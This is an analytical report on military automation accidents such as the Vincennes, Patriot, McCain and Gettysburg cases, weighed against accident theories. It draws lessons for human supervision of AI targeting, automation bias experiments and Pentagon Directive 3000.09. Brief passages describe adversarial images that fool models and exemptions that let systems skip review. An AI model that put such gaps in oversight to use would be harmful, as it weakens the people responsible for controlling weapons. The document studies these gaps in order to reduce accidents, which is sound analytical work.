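To support his own theory, Ding adds that the Navy developed Aegis under software standard 1679A, which relied heavily on the waterfall model and restricted collaboration between designers and users. This supports the engineer Matt Jaffe's complaint that naval officers spent only a few hours giving RCA comments on the specification. Even so, Admiral Crowe doubted that correct heights would have changed the outcome.

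Ding counted words in the Navy's report and found no mention of RCA, nearly 20 references to the operators' experience, and nine to the shortage of time or the complexity of the system. RCA's absence supports his argument that the inquiry ignored the factory, but slightly less than it seems to, because General Electric had bought RCA in 1986 and an investigator writing in 1988 might have used the new owner's name. The inquiry did recommend changes to the displays, so it considered the design, but not who had produced it or how.

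Rochlin, one of the founders of high reliability research, had made a similar complaint much earlier. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990), he wrote that the Navy had asked whether the captain was culpable when it should have asked why his information was so far from reality. Borrowing from Perrow, he answered that computers had tied units and levels of command more closely together, so a misunderstanding in one place was harder to contain. He contrasted the Vincennes with USS Sides, whose simpler equipment, he argued, led to the right judgement "in precisely the same circumstances". But the circumstances differed, because Sides was neither fighting gunboats nor in the airliner's path.

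The two Patriot shootdowns need different explanations, although Ding treats them as one case. The loss of the F/A-18 comes closest to a normal accident, because it required a combination of a false track, apparent confirmation from several batteries and a misunderstood order. However, crews in the region had been seeing false missile tracks for weeks.

The Tornado shootdown is a weaker example of Perrow's theory, though Scharre uses it as an illustration. He also quotes the Defense Science Board's remark that the poor performance of IFF was "not exactly a surprise". A defender of Perrow could fairly reply that people knew about each fault, but nobody predicted that a jet without a working transponder would descend towards a battery whose communications equipment had not yet arrived. But planners can foresee that a battery relying on one method of identification needs only one further failure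 to be in trouble, without predicting which failure it will be.

High reliability theory explains the Patriot crews' training, which taught them to trust the machine and so discouraged the first two of Weick's habits. Ding's theory explains the classification fault that testers had found and developers had not fully corrected. Ding's theory explains the Tornado's silent transponder less well. He says that Patriot's interpretation of IFF signals was central to the friendly-fire incidents, but the RAF board found that the Tornado had probably sent no reply to interpret. His theory also doesn't explain the delay in the battery's communications equipment, which was not caused by late consultation with users.

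The McCain collision supports Ding's explanation best, because the ship's control system lacked human-factors reviews and sailors disliked its touchscreens. Ding quotes the acquisition specialist Eric Lofgren, who thought the Navy should have tried the system on smaller ships first and revised it using constant feedback from users. Perrow's theory also explains part of the accident, since letting sailors transfer each propeller's throttle separately added complexity that the ship seldom needed. Commander Sanchez's unwitting removal of a safeguard fits high reliability theory poorly, but the theory does account for the danger of an untrained, exhausted crew like his.

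The Gettysburg case is a useful check on the three explanations because Ding did not choose it, and it has features that fit all of them. The coinciding equipment faults fit Perrow's theory, and the lack of joint practice and the unreported IFF failures fit high reliability theory. Retired captain Kevin Eyer's account of software delivered with undisclosed defects fits Ding's explanation.

The case counts most against the optimism of high reliability theory. Its researchers had used aircraft carriers as their model of a reliable organisation, yet in combat a carrier's staff took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. Discipline also varies between organisations that use similar equipment. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how an organisation's policies shape automation bias. Better policies may well reduce errors, but two Aegis cruisers have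 still shot down the wrong aircraft.

### The Kabul airlift

Ding uses the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 as evidence that a different way of developing software gives better results. American forces and their partners flew out more than 120,000 people in a chaotic 17 days. The Air Force assigned arrival and departure slots with planning software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which builds in short cycles and tests each version with users. An earlier modernisation programme, which the Air Force awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006, still had little contact with users a decade later.

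The airlift soon outgrew the software, which began to have trouble loading as the military planned and directed 2,627 flights. Kessel Run's engineers added computing capacity and made the mission display more compact. They tested the changes in a separate copy of the software while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. The repairs took 12 hours. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, told Ding that this would have been impossible if users had seen the software only after a single large release.

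The episode is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs. It is much weaker evidence that such contact prevents accidents, because this software also failed under conditions its developers had not provided for. The repair may also have been fast partly because engineers could add computing capacity remotely. In 1991 the Patriot office wrote its correction within five days of receiving the Israeli data, but the tape took ten more days to reach Dhahran.

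Some mistakes are also tolerable in a planning tool but not in a weapon. Ding acknowledges this, giving the example of an aircraft that takes off without refuelling support and has to land where nobody will accept its passengers. The Patriot crew facing the Tornado had about a minute, so a 12-hour repair would not have helped them. Ding also concedes that Kessel Run proved itself on one mission, not over years of use.

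A larger problem is that his three main cases are all accidents, which he chose partly because other writers had used them to illustrate the rival theories. They are fair cases for challenging those theories, but they cannot show how much waterfall development raises the risk of an accident. By his own account, most military software was built this way. If nine in ten systems were, about nine in ten accidents would involve waterfall development even if it had no effect on the risk. A proper test would also need waterfall systems that caused no accidents and systems built in short cycles that did.

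Much of Ding's evidence on the developers' side comes from interviews in 2022 and 2023. Jaffe was recalling the 1970s, Hawley had spent years criticising Patriot, and Beachkofski was describing his own organisation's success. The interviews cover what official inquiries left out, but a contractor's records from the time would be stronger evidence.

### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Perrow and the high reliability researchers both mistakenly equate safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses, so a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe.

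In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) describes a planned naval aviation test in which a pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile, as instructed. Although nothing had broken and the pilot had made no mistake, the software fired a live missile instead. An antenna was in the dummy's way, and the software was designed to choose a better-placed missile in that situation.

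Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Her accident model, STAMP, begins with constraints, such as a rule that crews must not launch missiles at friendly aircraft. People, software and organisations enforce these constraints at several levels, from the operator to the legislature. Each level gives instructions to the one below and needs accurate reports back. Every controller, human or machine, also works from a model of what is happening. Accidents often occur when that model no longer matches reality and an action that would be correct in the imagined situation is dangerous in the real one.

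In each of the six cases, a person or computer was wrong about the situation. The Vincennes crew believed an F-14 was diving at them. The computer at Dhahran had the wrong position for the Scud. The Patriot tactical director thought his order would only prepare the launchers, the McCain's helmsman thought the steering had failed, and the Gettysburg crew thought every friendly aircraft had landed. The practical question is which report would have corrected the error, and why it did not arrive.

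McCarthy applied the method to the Tornado shootdown in a thesis that Leveson supervised. He started with the battery and the aircraft and worked up through the battalion, the British air wing, and the separate land and air commands to the headquarters in Qatar. At each level he asked what should have prevented the shootdown and what the people there believed.

The analysis shows how one delayed shipment removed several protections. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it had no data link to its battalion. Battalions normally used that link to send identification codes and other units' information about aircraft. The battalion could also have used it to send narrower criteria for recognising Iraqi missiles. McCarthy notes that the battalion could still have passed on the criteria by voice for the crew to type in. It did not, perhaps because it assumed that Mode 4 would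 identify any friendly aircraft.

Others seem to have relied on safeguards elsewhere. The air wing checked only Mode 4 before take-off and expected someone to report any later fault, while the Tornado's crew trusted their cockpit warning. Liaison officers linked the land and air commands, yet the landing procedure took no account of the Patriot batteries. McCarthy also saw a weakness in the usual ground check. If the people who load the codes use the same set to test them, the check can show that the equipment works but not that the codes are right.

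The other three theories explain this pattern less well. The combination was not especially mysterious, the crew had followed its training, and much of the trouble arose between organisations that software developers did not control. However, McCarthy's diagram omits Raytheon and the officials who bought Patriot, although Leveson's general model covers development as well as operations. His analysis therefore treats the broad missile criteria mainly as something commanders should have adjusted, and leaves out the question that interests Ding.

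The method also makes it easy to find fault in hindsight, because an analyst who looks for missing controls at seven points will nearly always find some. McCarthy writes that all systems naturally drift towards higher risk, but his two main examples, a failed transponder and a late shipment, look more like sudden problems than gradual drift.

Finding hazards in advance is a better test of the approach. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency applied a related method to its new ballistic missile defences shortly before deployment. The published account uses a fictional system to protect the real design. In one scenario, the commands to enable and disable firing travel on different channels, so a delay could make them arrive in the wrong order. In another, an operator switches off every rule for dropping old tracks, and an accidental "weapons free" command then enables a launch station when there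 is nothing to shoot at. Leveson stresses that every component in the second scenario works as intended. The examples show that analysts can find such interactions before an accident, which Perrow's theory gives little reason to expect. However, we cannot tell from the examples how many other interactions the analysts missed.

Leveson and Ding agree that many accidents originate in early design, but they draw opposite lessons about how to write software. Leveson calls it "nonsensical" to argue that engineers must build something before they can know what to build. For safety-critical work, she rejects Agile methods, which develop software in short cycles. Her model is the Space Shuttle's flight software, whose developers wrote detailed requirements before writing any code and tested the code at length. Ding accepts that continuous delivery may be unsuitable for nuclear command systems, but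 recommends more agile development for most other systems.

The accidents support part of each position. Jaffe's complaint about Aegis and the missing reviews of the McCain's bridge are reasons to involve users and specialists early. An armed force could do that and still insist on complete written requirements. The accidents offer much less support for delivering a weapon's software in frequent instalments, since a half-finished revision may have made the clock error at Dhahran dangerous.

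## What the accidents imply for people supervising AI

The software in these accidents followed rules that programmers had written by hand. Armed forces now also use AI-enabled systems, in which a trained model classifies, recommends or acts. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. With it, 20 people in an Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively to speed up its attacks on Iran in 2026.

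An inquiry into an accident involving a trained model would be the best evidence of how people supervise one. Researchers who draw lessons for AI argue mainly from Patriot, Aegis and civilian machines instead, so their arguments hold only to the extent that trained models resemble the older software.

### What carries over

Supervising AI most resembles these accidents in the limits people face. A crew with one minute to decide has the same time limit whether programmers wrote the classification rules or a model learned them. Faster analysis may even leave less time for checking, if commanders use the hours it saves to attack sooner. People also still find it hard to stay attentive to a screen when little is happening on it.

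People may trust automation too much more often as it improves. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Displays matter as much with AI as they did with older systems. The watch on the Gettysburg did not know that its IFF was malfunctioning, and a model that labels a contact with high confidence could likewise leave a crew unaware that the model's input was poor.

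Hawley thinks human factors specialists can predict very well what kinds of mistakes people will make with a system, but not when or how often. If he is right, the accidents are a fair guide to the mistakes people will make with AI, though a poorer guide to the mistakes AI itself will make.

### What a trained model changes

Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were written down, so the RAF board could explain why the Tornado had met them and recommend tighter ones. Engineers train a model by giving a program many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers are mostly right. They can specify the task and the accuracy they want, but nobody writes a complete rule for what counts as a missile. An investigator who asked why the model had misclassified a jet might find no single criterion to correct.

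Bode and Watts (2021) blur this difference in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They write that Patriot's targeting algorithm "was trained on a data set" that was not specific enough, but their source, the RAF board, described classification criteria.

A model's errors are also harder to list in advance and to spot. Kahn and colleagues note that AI's mistakes often look plausible. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of a language model that cites a nonexistent article but attributes it to a real author or journal. A Patriot operator, by contrast, could at least check whether a supposed missile was flying at an aircraft's speed.

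Retraining a model to correct one mistake can change its answers in other cases, so what a crew has learned about the model's weak points may no longer be true after an update.

These are differences of degree. Patriot has more than 3.5 million lines of code, and Bode and Watts point out that nobody can test such a system in every situation. Badly explained updates were also a hazard before AI. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report on automation bias describes how Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Tesla changed the driver-assistance software in two million cars in December 2023 and sent drivers a written summary that they could ignore.

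### Hawley's three requirements

Hawley argues that to use highly automated weapons prudently, users must accept that the system makes mistakes and learn from experience when to trust it. They also need expertise, which comes from hands-on practice with "tough cases". He says crews who learn only rote drills become brittle in the same sense as the software. Developers must also work with expert users on prototypes, while there is still time and money to change the design.

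It is hard to learn about an accurate model's mistakes from experience because they are rare. If a model misclassifies one track in 10,000 and a soldier sees 20 tracks a day, she will see a mistake about once every 500 days. If the developers update the model every three months, she will see a mistake in only about one version in six. Her trust would rest almost entirely on successes, as it did for many Patriot crews before 2003. Instructors would have to collect mistakes from tests and other units and reproduce them in a simulator. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce Patriot's false missile tracks in Kuwait.

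Hawley uses the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for the range between manual control and fully reliable automation. In that range, the machine still needs a person to intervene at critical moments, but the person has been watching rather than acting and may intervene late or wrongly. In 2017, Hawley expected armed forces to remain in the middle ground for the foreseeable future. AI has improved enormously since then, but a better model removes the problem only if it no longer needs human intervention. Until then, people intervene less often as models improve, so they get less practice.

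Hawley's own doubts weaken his second requirement. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" and says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for the job. Hard training probably makes crews better, but he does not say how much would make them reliable.

### Experiments with good and bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI use its advice more sensibly. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of these rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion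 that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after getting its advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale, where few people scored. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their curve includes switches to the right answer, so it measures reliance rather than error. Taking the advice was often reasonable, since participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

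In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
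| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of AI trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, estimated for trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

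The last row is doubtful evidence of the widespread reluctance to accept correct advice that Kahn and colleagues infer from it, because the count seems to include trials in which the participant already agreed with the AI. The AI advised in about four rounds out of nine, so 702 people doing five easier rounds each should produce about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 AI trials in total, close to the 1,592 in the table. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would therefore appear in the table as rejecting good advice.

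The difference between cadets and the public in following bad advice is more convincing, and it remained after adjustment for practice scores and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and ChatGPT appeared in between.

Even a well-trained cadet in this experiment had an easier job than a Patriot operator. The session took about 12 minutes, and nobody's life was at stake. Half the advice was wrong, whereas an operator may go months before the system makes a mistake. The design also could not test errors of omission. Earlier work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a "conservative" view of its use and oversight. That finding is encouraging, but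 it does not show how those groups would act on watch.

### Army and Navy habits

Organisations also teach people how far to trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis in a 2024 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and crews learned by rote. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do by hand even with the automation on. It also warned in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the Army favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy favoured people's, but that neither service had eliminated the risk of accidents.

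In December 2024, a month after the report came out, the Gettysburg fired at two American jets. The incident supports the last part of the report's conclusion but complicates the rest, because Navy investigators found that people had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, a fault the report associates with the Army.

The 1991 manual suggests how this can happen in a service that distrusts its machines. After the warning about faulty IFF, it tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that has not replied. If there is no time, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew could follow all of this, including the warning, and still shoot down a friendly jet with a broken transponder. It is unclear whether the Gettysburg's crew had learned the same rule. An armed force that adopts AI will need to tell crews what to do when the model produces no answer, as well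 as how far to trust its answers.

The comparison is limited because it rests on a few accidents and the services differ in more than their attitude to automation. For example, a cruiser has a roomful of people to share the work, while a Patriot control van has two.

### Has human control become nominal?

Bode and Watts think air defence crews have already lost meaningful control in some situations. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied accidents involving four of them. Besides the Vincennes and Patriot cases, they examined the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

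They argue that crews cannot deliberate about a target because the systems are too fast and too complex, and that each upgrade has left people with less to decide. They add that states, by accepting this for decades, have set a low standard for human control without ever debating it.

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for real control. An operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the surrounding situation, and must be able to question the machine's decision. Trained models make the first condition especially hard to meet. A crew can learn where a model has failed before, but even the model's engineers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

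The Patriot shootdowns support the argument best. The crews in 2003 had little time, did not know about important weaknesses in the system and had learned not to question it. The airliner cases support the argument less well. On the Vincennes, the system had the right data, but people misreported it. Bode and Watts wrongly write that the instruments correctly showed a descent.

The Iranian crew that shot down Flight 752 had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the crew's Tor-M1 missile system was probably in manual mode, since an airliner does not fly like the cruise missile the crew took it for. If so, giving people more of the decision would not have helped. Bode and Watts argue that blaming "human error" hides how the technology shapes the decision, which is fair when a system has a short-range radar and no link to a wider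 network. But being rushed and cut off would be dangerous even with very little automation.

Some crews have also exercised real control. In 2003, Alpha Battery had just enough extra time to check the flight data, and its officers held fire. Crews seem to have control in name only when they lack either the time to check or independent information to check against. This claim is narrower than Bode and Watts's but easier to defend.

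### Who takes the blame

An operator with little control can still receive most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's comparison, blaming the operator damages that person's reputation and protects the technology's.

Her main examples are civilian. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people aboard died. Regulators considered an autopilot to be working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover could only be the pilot's failure. A rule that a person must approve an AI's recommendation could shift blame to that person in the same way if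 nobody asks whether they were able to judge it.

Elish also discusses a case closer to military AI, the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. Uber's software had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking down, but her job was the kind of monitoring that people do badly.

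Some of the military cases follow this pattern. Early reports blamed the Tornado's dead crew, and the Navy court-martialed Chief Petty Officer Butler of the McCain. But the Navy punished nobody aboard the Vincennes, and government auditors blamed software for the failure at Dhahran.

Elish gives the Therac-25 as a civilian counterexample, similar to Dhahran. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. In both cases, investigators could point to an error in the program. With a trained model, they may not find such a definite error, which would make it more convenient to blame the operator.

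Her idea does not excuse everyone near the controls, because the captains of the McCain and the Gettysburg had real authority and made poor decisions with it.

### The case for relying on the machine

People also make deadly mistakes that have nothing to do with software. Automation can stop attacks that people cannot, and Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 is good evidence of this. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argues that human control is "not the holy grail of safe AI". A ship's self-defence system may have to react faster than any person can, and a supervisor may be unable to follow hundreds of drones that share data and change their behaviour in flight. Adding a person in such cases can make the results worse. Bode and Watts would agree that the supervisor has little control, but they conclude that states should limit the machine, while this writer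 wants to look for other safeguards.

In an invented example, an operator who identifies 80 per cent of contacts correctly gets advice from a model. The table shows the share of final answers that are right, assuming the model's mistakes are unrelated to the operator's.

| How the operator treats the advice | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | 80% |
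| Always follows it | 95% | 50% |
| Accepts half the right corrections and a tenth of the wrong ones | 89% | 81% |

The 89 per cent comes from 0.8 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.1) + 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.891. While the model works well, a careful supervisor gets worse results than one who simply obeys it. When conditions change and the model does no better than chance, the same supervisor prevents a collapse. Requiring a human check is therefore valuable where the model may fail without warning, but harmful where it is dependable, and it is hard to know which situation a crew is in.

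AI might also prevent mistakes about who or what a target is. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, explained in 2018 that civilians die in military operations mainly because they are near a valid target or because the attackers mistake them for one. For CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski used studies of several thousand real incidents to work out how such harm happens and where AI could help. In the report's summary (CNA 2022), they expected AI to make harm less likely but not to eliminate it.

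The Vincennes case supports their view well, because the ship's computer held the evidence that would have contradicted the reported descent. A program could have warned the captain just by comparing two successive altitudes, without using AI.

Other mistakes begin with poor data. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Marguiles (2025) cites the Air Force inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to a mistaken US strike in Kabul in August 2021. He also cites the CNA report's suggestion that AI could give planners more information about how civilians in an area normally live and move. Such information might have made the planners in Kabul hesitate, but no model could have recovered details missing from their video.

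## Buying, testing and approving AI-enabled military systems

Many of the hazards behind these accidents entered service years earlier, through decisions about buying, testing and approving the systems. The main American policy on such decisions for AI-enabled weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

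### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses the target or a specific group of targets, though the computer may find, identify and rank the candidates. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. It is operator-supervised if a person can step in and stop it. By these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode.

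All these weapons must let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Their displays must make clear what the operator has to do, what the system will do by itself and what state it is in. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. Testers must use realistic conditions and look for unexpected behaviour. After any software change, they must check that it has not weakened critical safety features.

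Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

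Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the Pentagon conducts or waives these reviews. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

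### The exemption for defending ships and bases

An operator-supervised weapon can skip the senior reviews if its intended targets are equipment and it defends a crewed ship or vehicle, or a base with people on it, against sudden or massive attacks. A Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode meets these conditions, as does an Aegis ship set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. A trained model that classified tracks for either system could therefore enter service without the three officials' approval.

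The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since these attacks leave people the least time to act. But an automatic mode of this kind launched the missiles that killed Lieutenant White in 2003. The exemption depends on the intended target, and the Patriot crews in that incident thought they were facing a missile.

Exempt systems must still meet the rules on testing, displays and training, but they enter service without an independent check that the displays and training allow operators to exercise judgement. Patriot lacked such a check before 2003.

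A weapon's category can also depend more on orders than on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although an operator still decides whether it attacks. The directive forbids commanders from switching a semi-autonomous weapon to autonomous use without the required approval, so the safeguard depends on commanders obeying it.

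The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to equipment such as the McCain's steering console. It is less clear whether it applies to software that recommends targets at a headquarters. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

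### What counts as human judgement?

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same weakness that Hawley saw in "positive human control". As Just Security explains, the phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

That is a good reason not to set one level for every weapon, but developers could still set a measurable level for each one by stating how long operators will have to decide and what share of the computer's mistakes they must catch. They could then test ordinary crews by planting false tracks in exercises. If crews caught 30 independent false tracks out of 30, the developers could be about 95 per cent confident that crews would miss no more than one in ten under those conditions. The directive doesn't require such a figure, though it does require much more than a person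 at the console.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive never uses the phrase "in the loop", and it expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had earlier made the same point about the 2012 version.

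### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

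In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the safeguards would risk friendly fire. He asked how the new version would prevent it, including when AI only recommends a target. Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias with Kahn, was less worried and told NOTUS he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first. He had led the previous revision, so he was partly defending his own work. But he also wanted Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law.

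A Senate committee approved a bill in June that would do some of this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the review process into law and spell out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise the system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. These requirements are clearer than the directive's wording, but they cover only what the equipment must allow and set no standard for how well people must perform with it. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer the Arms Control Association considered final passage uncertain.

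### Buying software in short cycles

The Pentagon's traditional way of buying weapons suits hardware better than software. Its fixed stages reduce the risk of spending heavily on a design that will not work (Caspers 2020, *DOD's Artificial Intelligence*), but software improves through repeated revision. According to *Machine Failing*, the National Research Council found in 2010 that users often participated "too little and too late" in the Pentagon's information technology projects.

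In March 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make its Software Acquisition Pathway, created in 2020, the preferred route for software in weapons and business systems. Programmes using the pathway are expected to deliver usable software at least once a year and to agree in writing how users will take part. The following month, an executive order directed the Pentagon to favour commercial products and faster forms of contract. The pressure for speed continued in November 2026, when Hegseth reissued a memo meant to shorten approvals for anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

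Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that short development cycles improve safety because users see the controls while engineers can still change them. RCA gave naval officers one meeting about Aegis, and sailors found the McCain's touchscreens too crowded only after the Navy had installed them. Orders alone may not change this. Ding expects established contractors to resist a new approach because they could lose work, and some procurement officials have spent their careers with the old one.

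The main objection is that frequent releases can outrun safety testing. Suppose a programme wants 95 per cent confidence that its model misreads no more than one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. If the model makes no mistakes in n independent test sorties, n must satisfy

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives about 30,000 sorties. A team releasing a new version every three months would have to test about 330 sorties a day, and a single mistake would raise the total to about 47,000. Even a model that passed could produce about four false alarms for every nine real missiles in a war like that of 2003.

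Simulation can supply those numbers cheaply, but only for situations somebody has thought to simulate. Developers can also run each new version on recordings from earlier tests. If they keep using the same recordings, though, they may end up tuning the model to those cases.

Developers can get early feedback without frequently releasing software to units in combat. The Army could show crews a new display every month while holding back changes to Patriot's classification software until testing was finished. That would address most of Ding's concern about controls and some of Leveson's about untested code. It would not help with a fault like the clock error at Dhahran, where crews needed the correction quickly.

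### Why reviewers cannot just read the model

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, studied how the Pentagon could make software both adaptable and trustworthy. Its report, *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), makes no recommendations on how to use AI because the committee thought the technology was changing too fast for specific advice. The committee thought most of its general advice would still apply, such as relying, where possible, on evidence that a computer can check instead of documents that people have read and approved.

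That caution is understandable, but it leaves buyers without specific guidance on AI. The chapter is more useful in explaining why trained models are hard to approve. Reviewers can inspect the design and code of ordinary software, but they can't tell whether a neural network is safe by reading the numbers inside it, of which there may be billions. A small change in the input can also cause a large change in the output.

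An enemy can alter an image in a way that people cannot see but that makes a model misidentify it. The same altered image often fools other models, even ones trained on different data. Two models that agree about a target may therefore be making the same mistake, much as several Patriot batteries did in 2003. Training a model on altered images can make it more robust.

The committee also discusses AI that writes software, citing a study that found security weaknesses in at least 40 per cent of the code from GitHub Copilot, an early assistant. That figure is weak evidence about current tools. The committee's more lasting point is that people still have to specify what the software should do, and often do so imprecisely. Patriot's missile criteria caused problems in 2003 even though the software applied them correctly. The committee suggests using AI to build prototypes quickly so that people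 can work out their requirements, which could give crews an early look at a new display. The Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted programming took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

### A smaller test office

Since reviewers learn so little from reading a model, they depend more on tests. The directive gives much of the responsibility to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which sets standards for realistic tests and directs the retesting of software after changes. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025), from the watchdog group POGO, points out that operational tests check whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specification.

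Hegseth's May 2025 cuts reduced the Pentagon's testing-oversight office from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). CBS News reported that the office was evaluating more than 230 weapon systems. The cuts therefore raised the number of systems per person from between two and three to about five. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within a week, made any new contracts subject to his deputy's review, and replaced the acting director.

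In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth argued that the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Former officials told Defense One that cuts to the office might weaken its second opinions without affecting safety, since the armed services run the tests themselves. The second opinion mattered in Patriot's case, however, because an Army request to release software had mostly ignored the crews' mistakes, and the office's director later criticised the standard of crew training.

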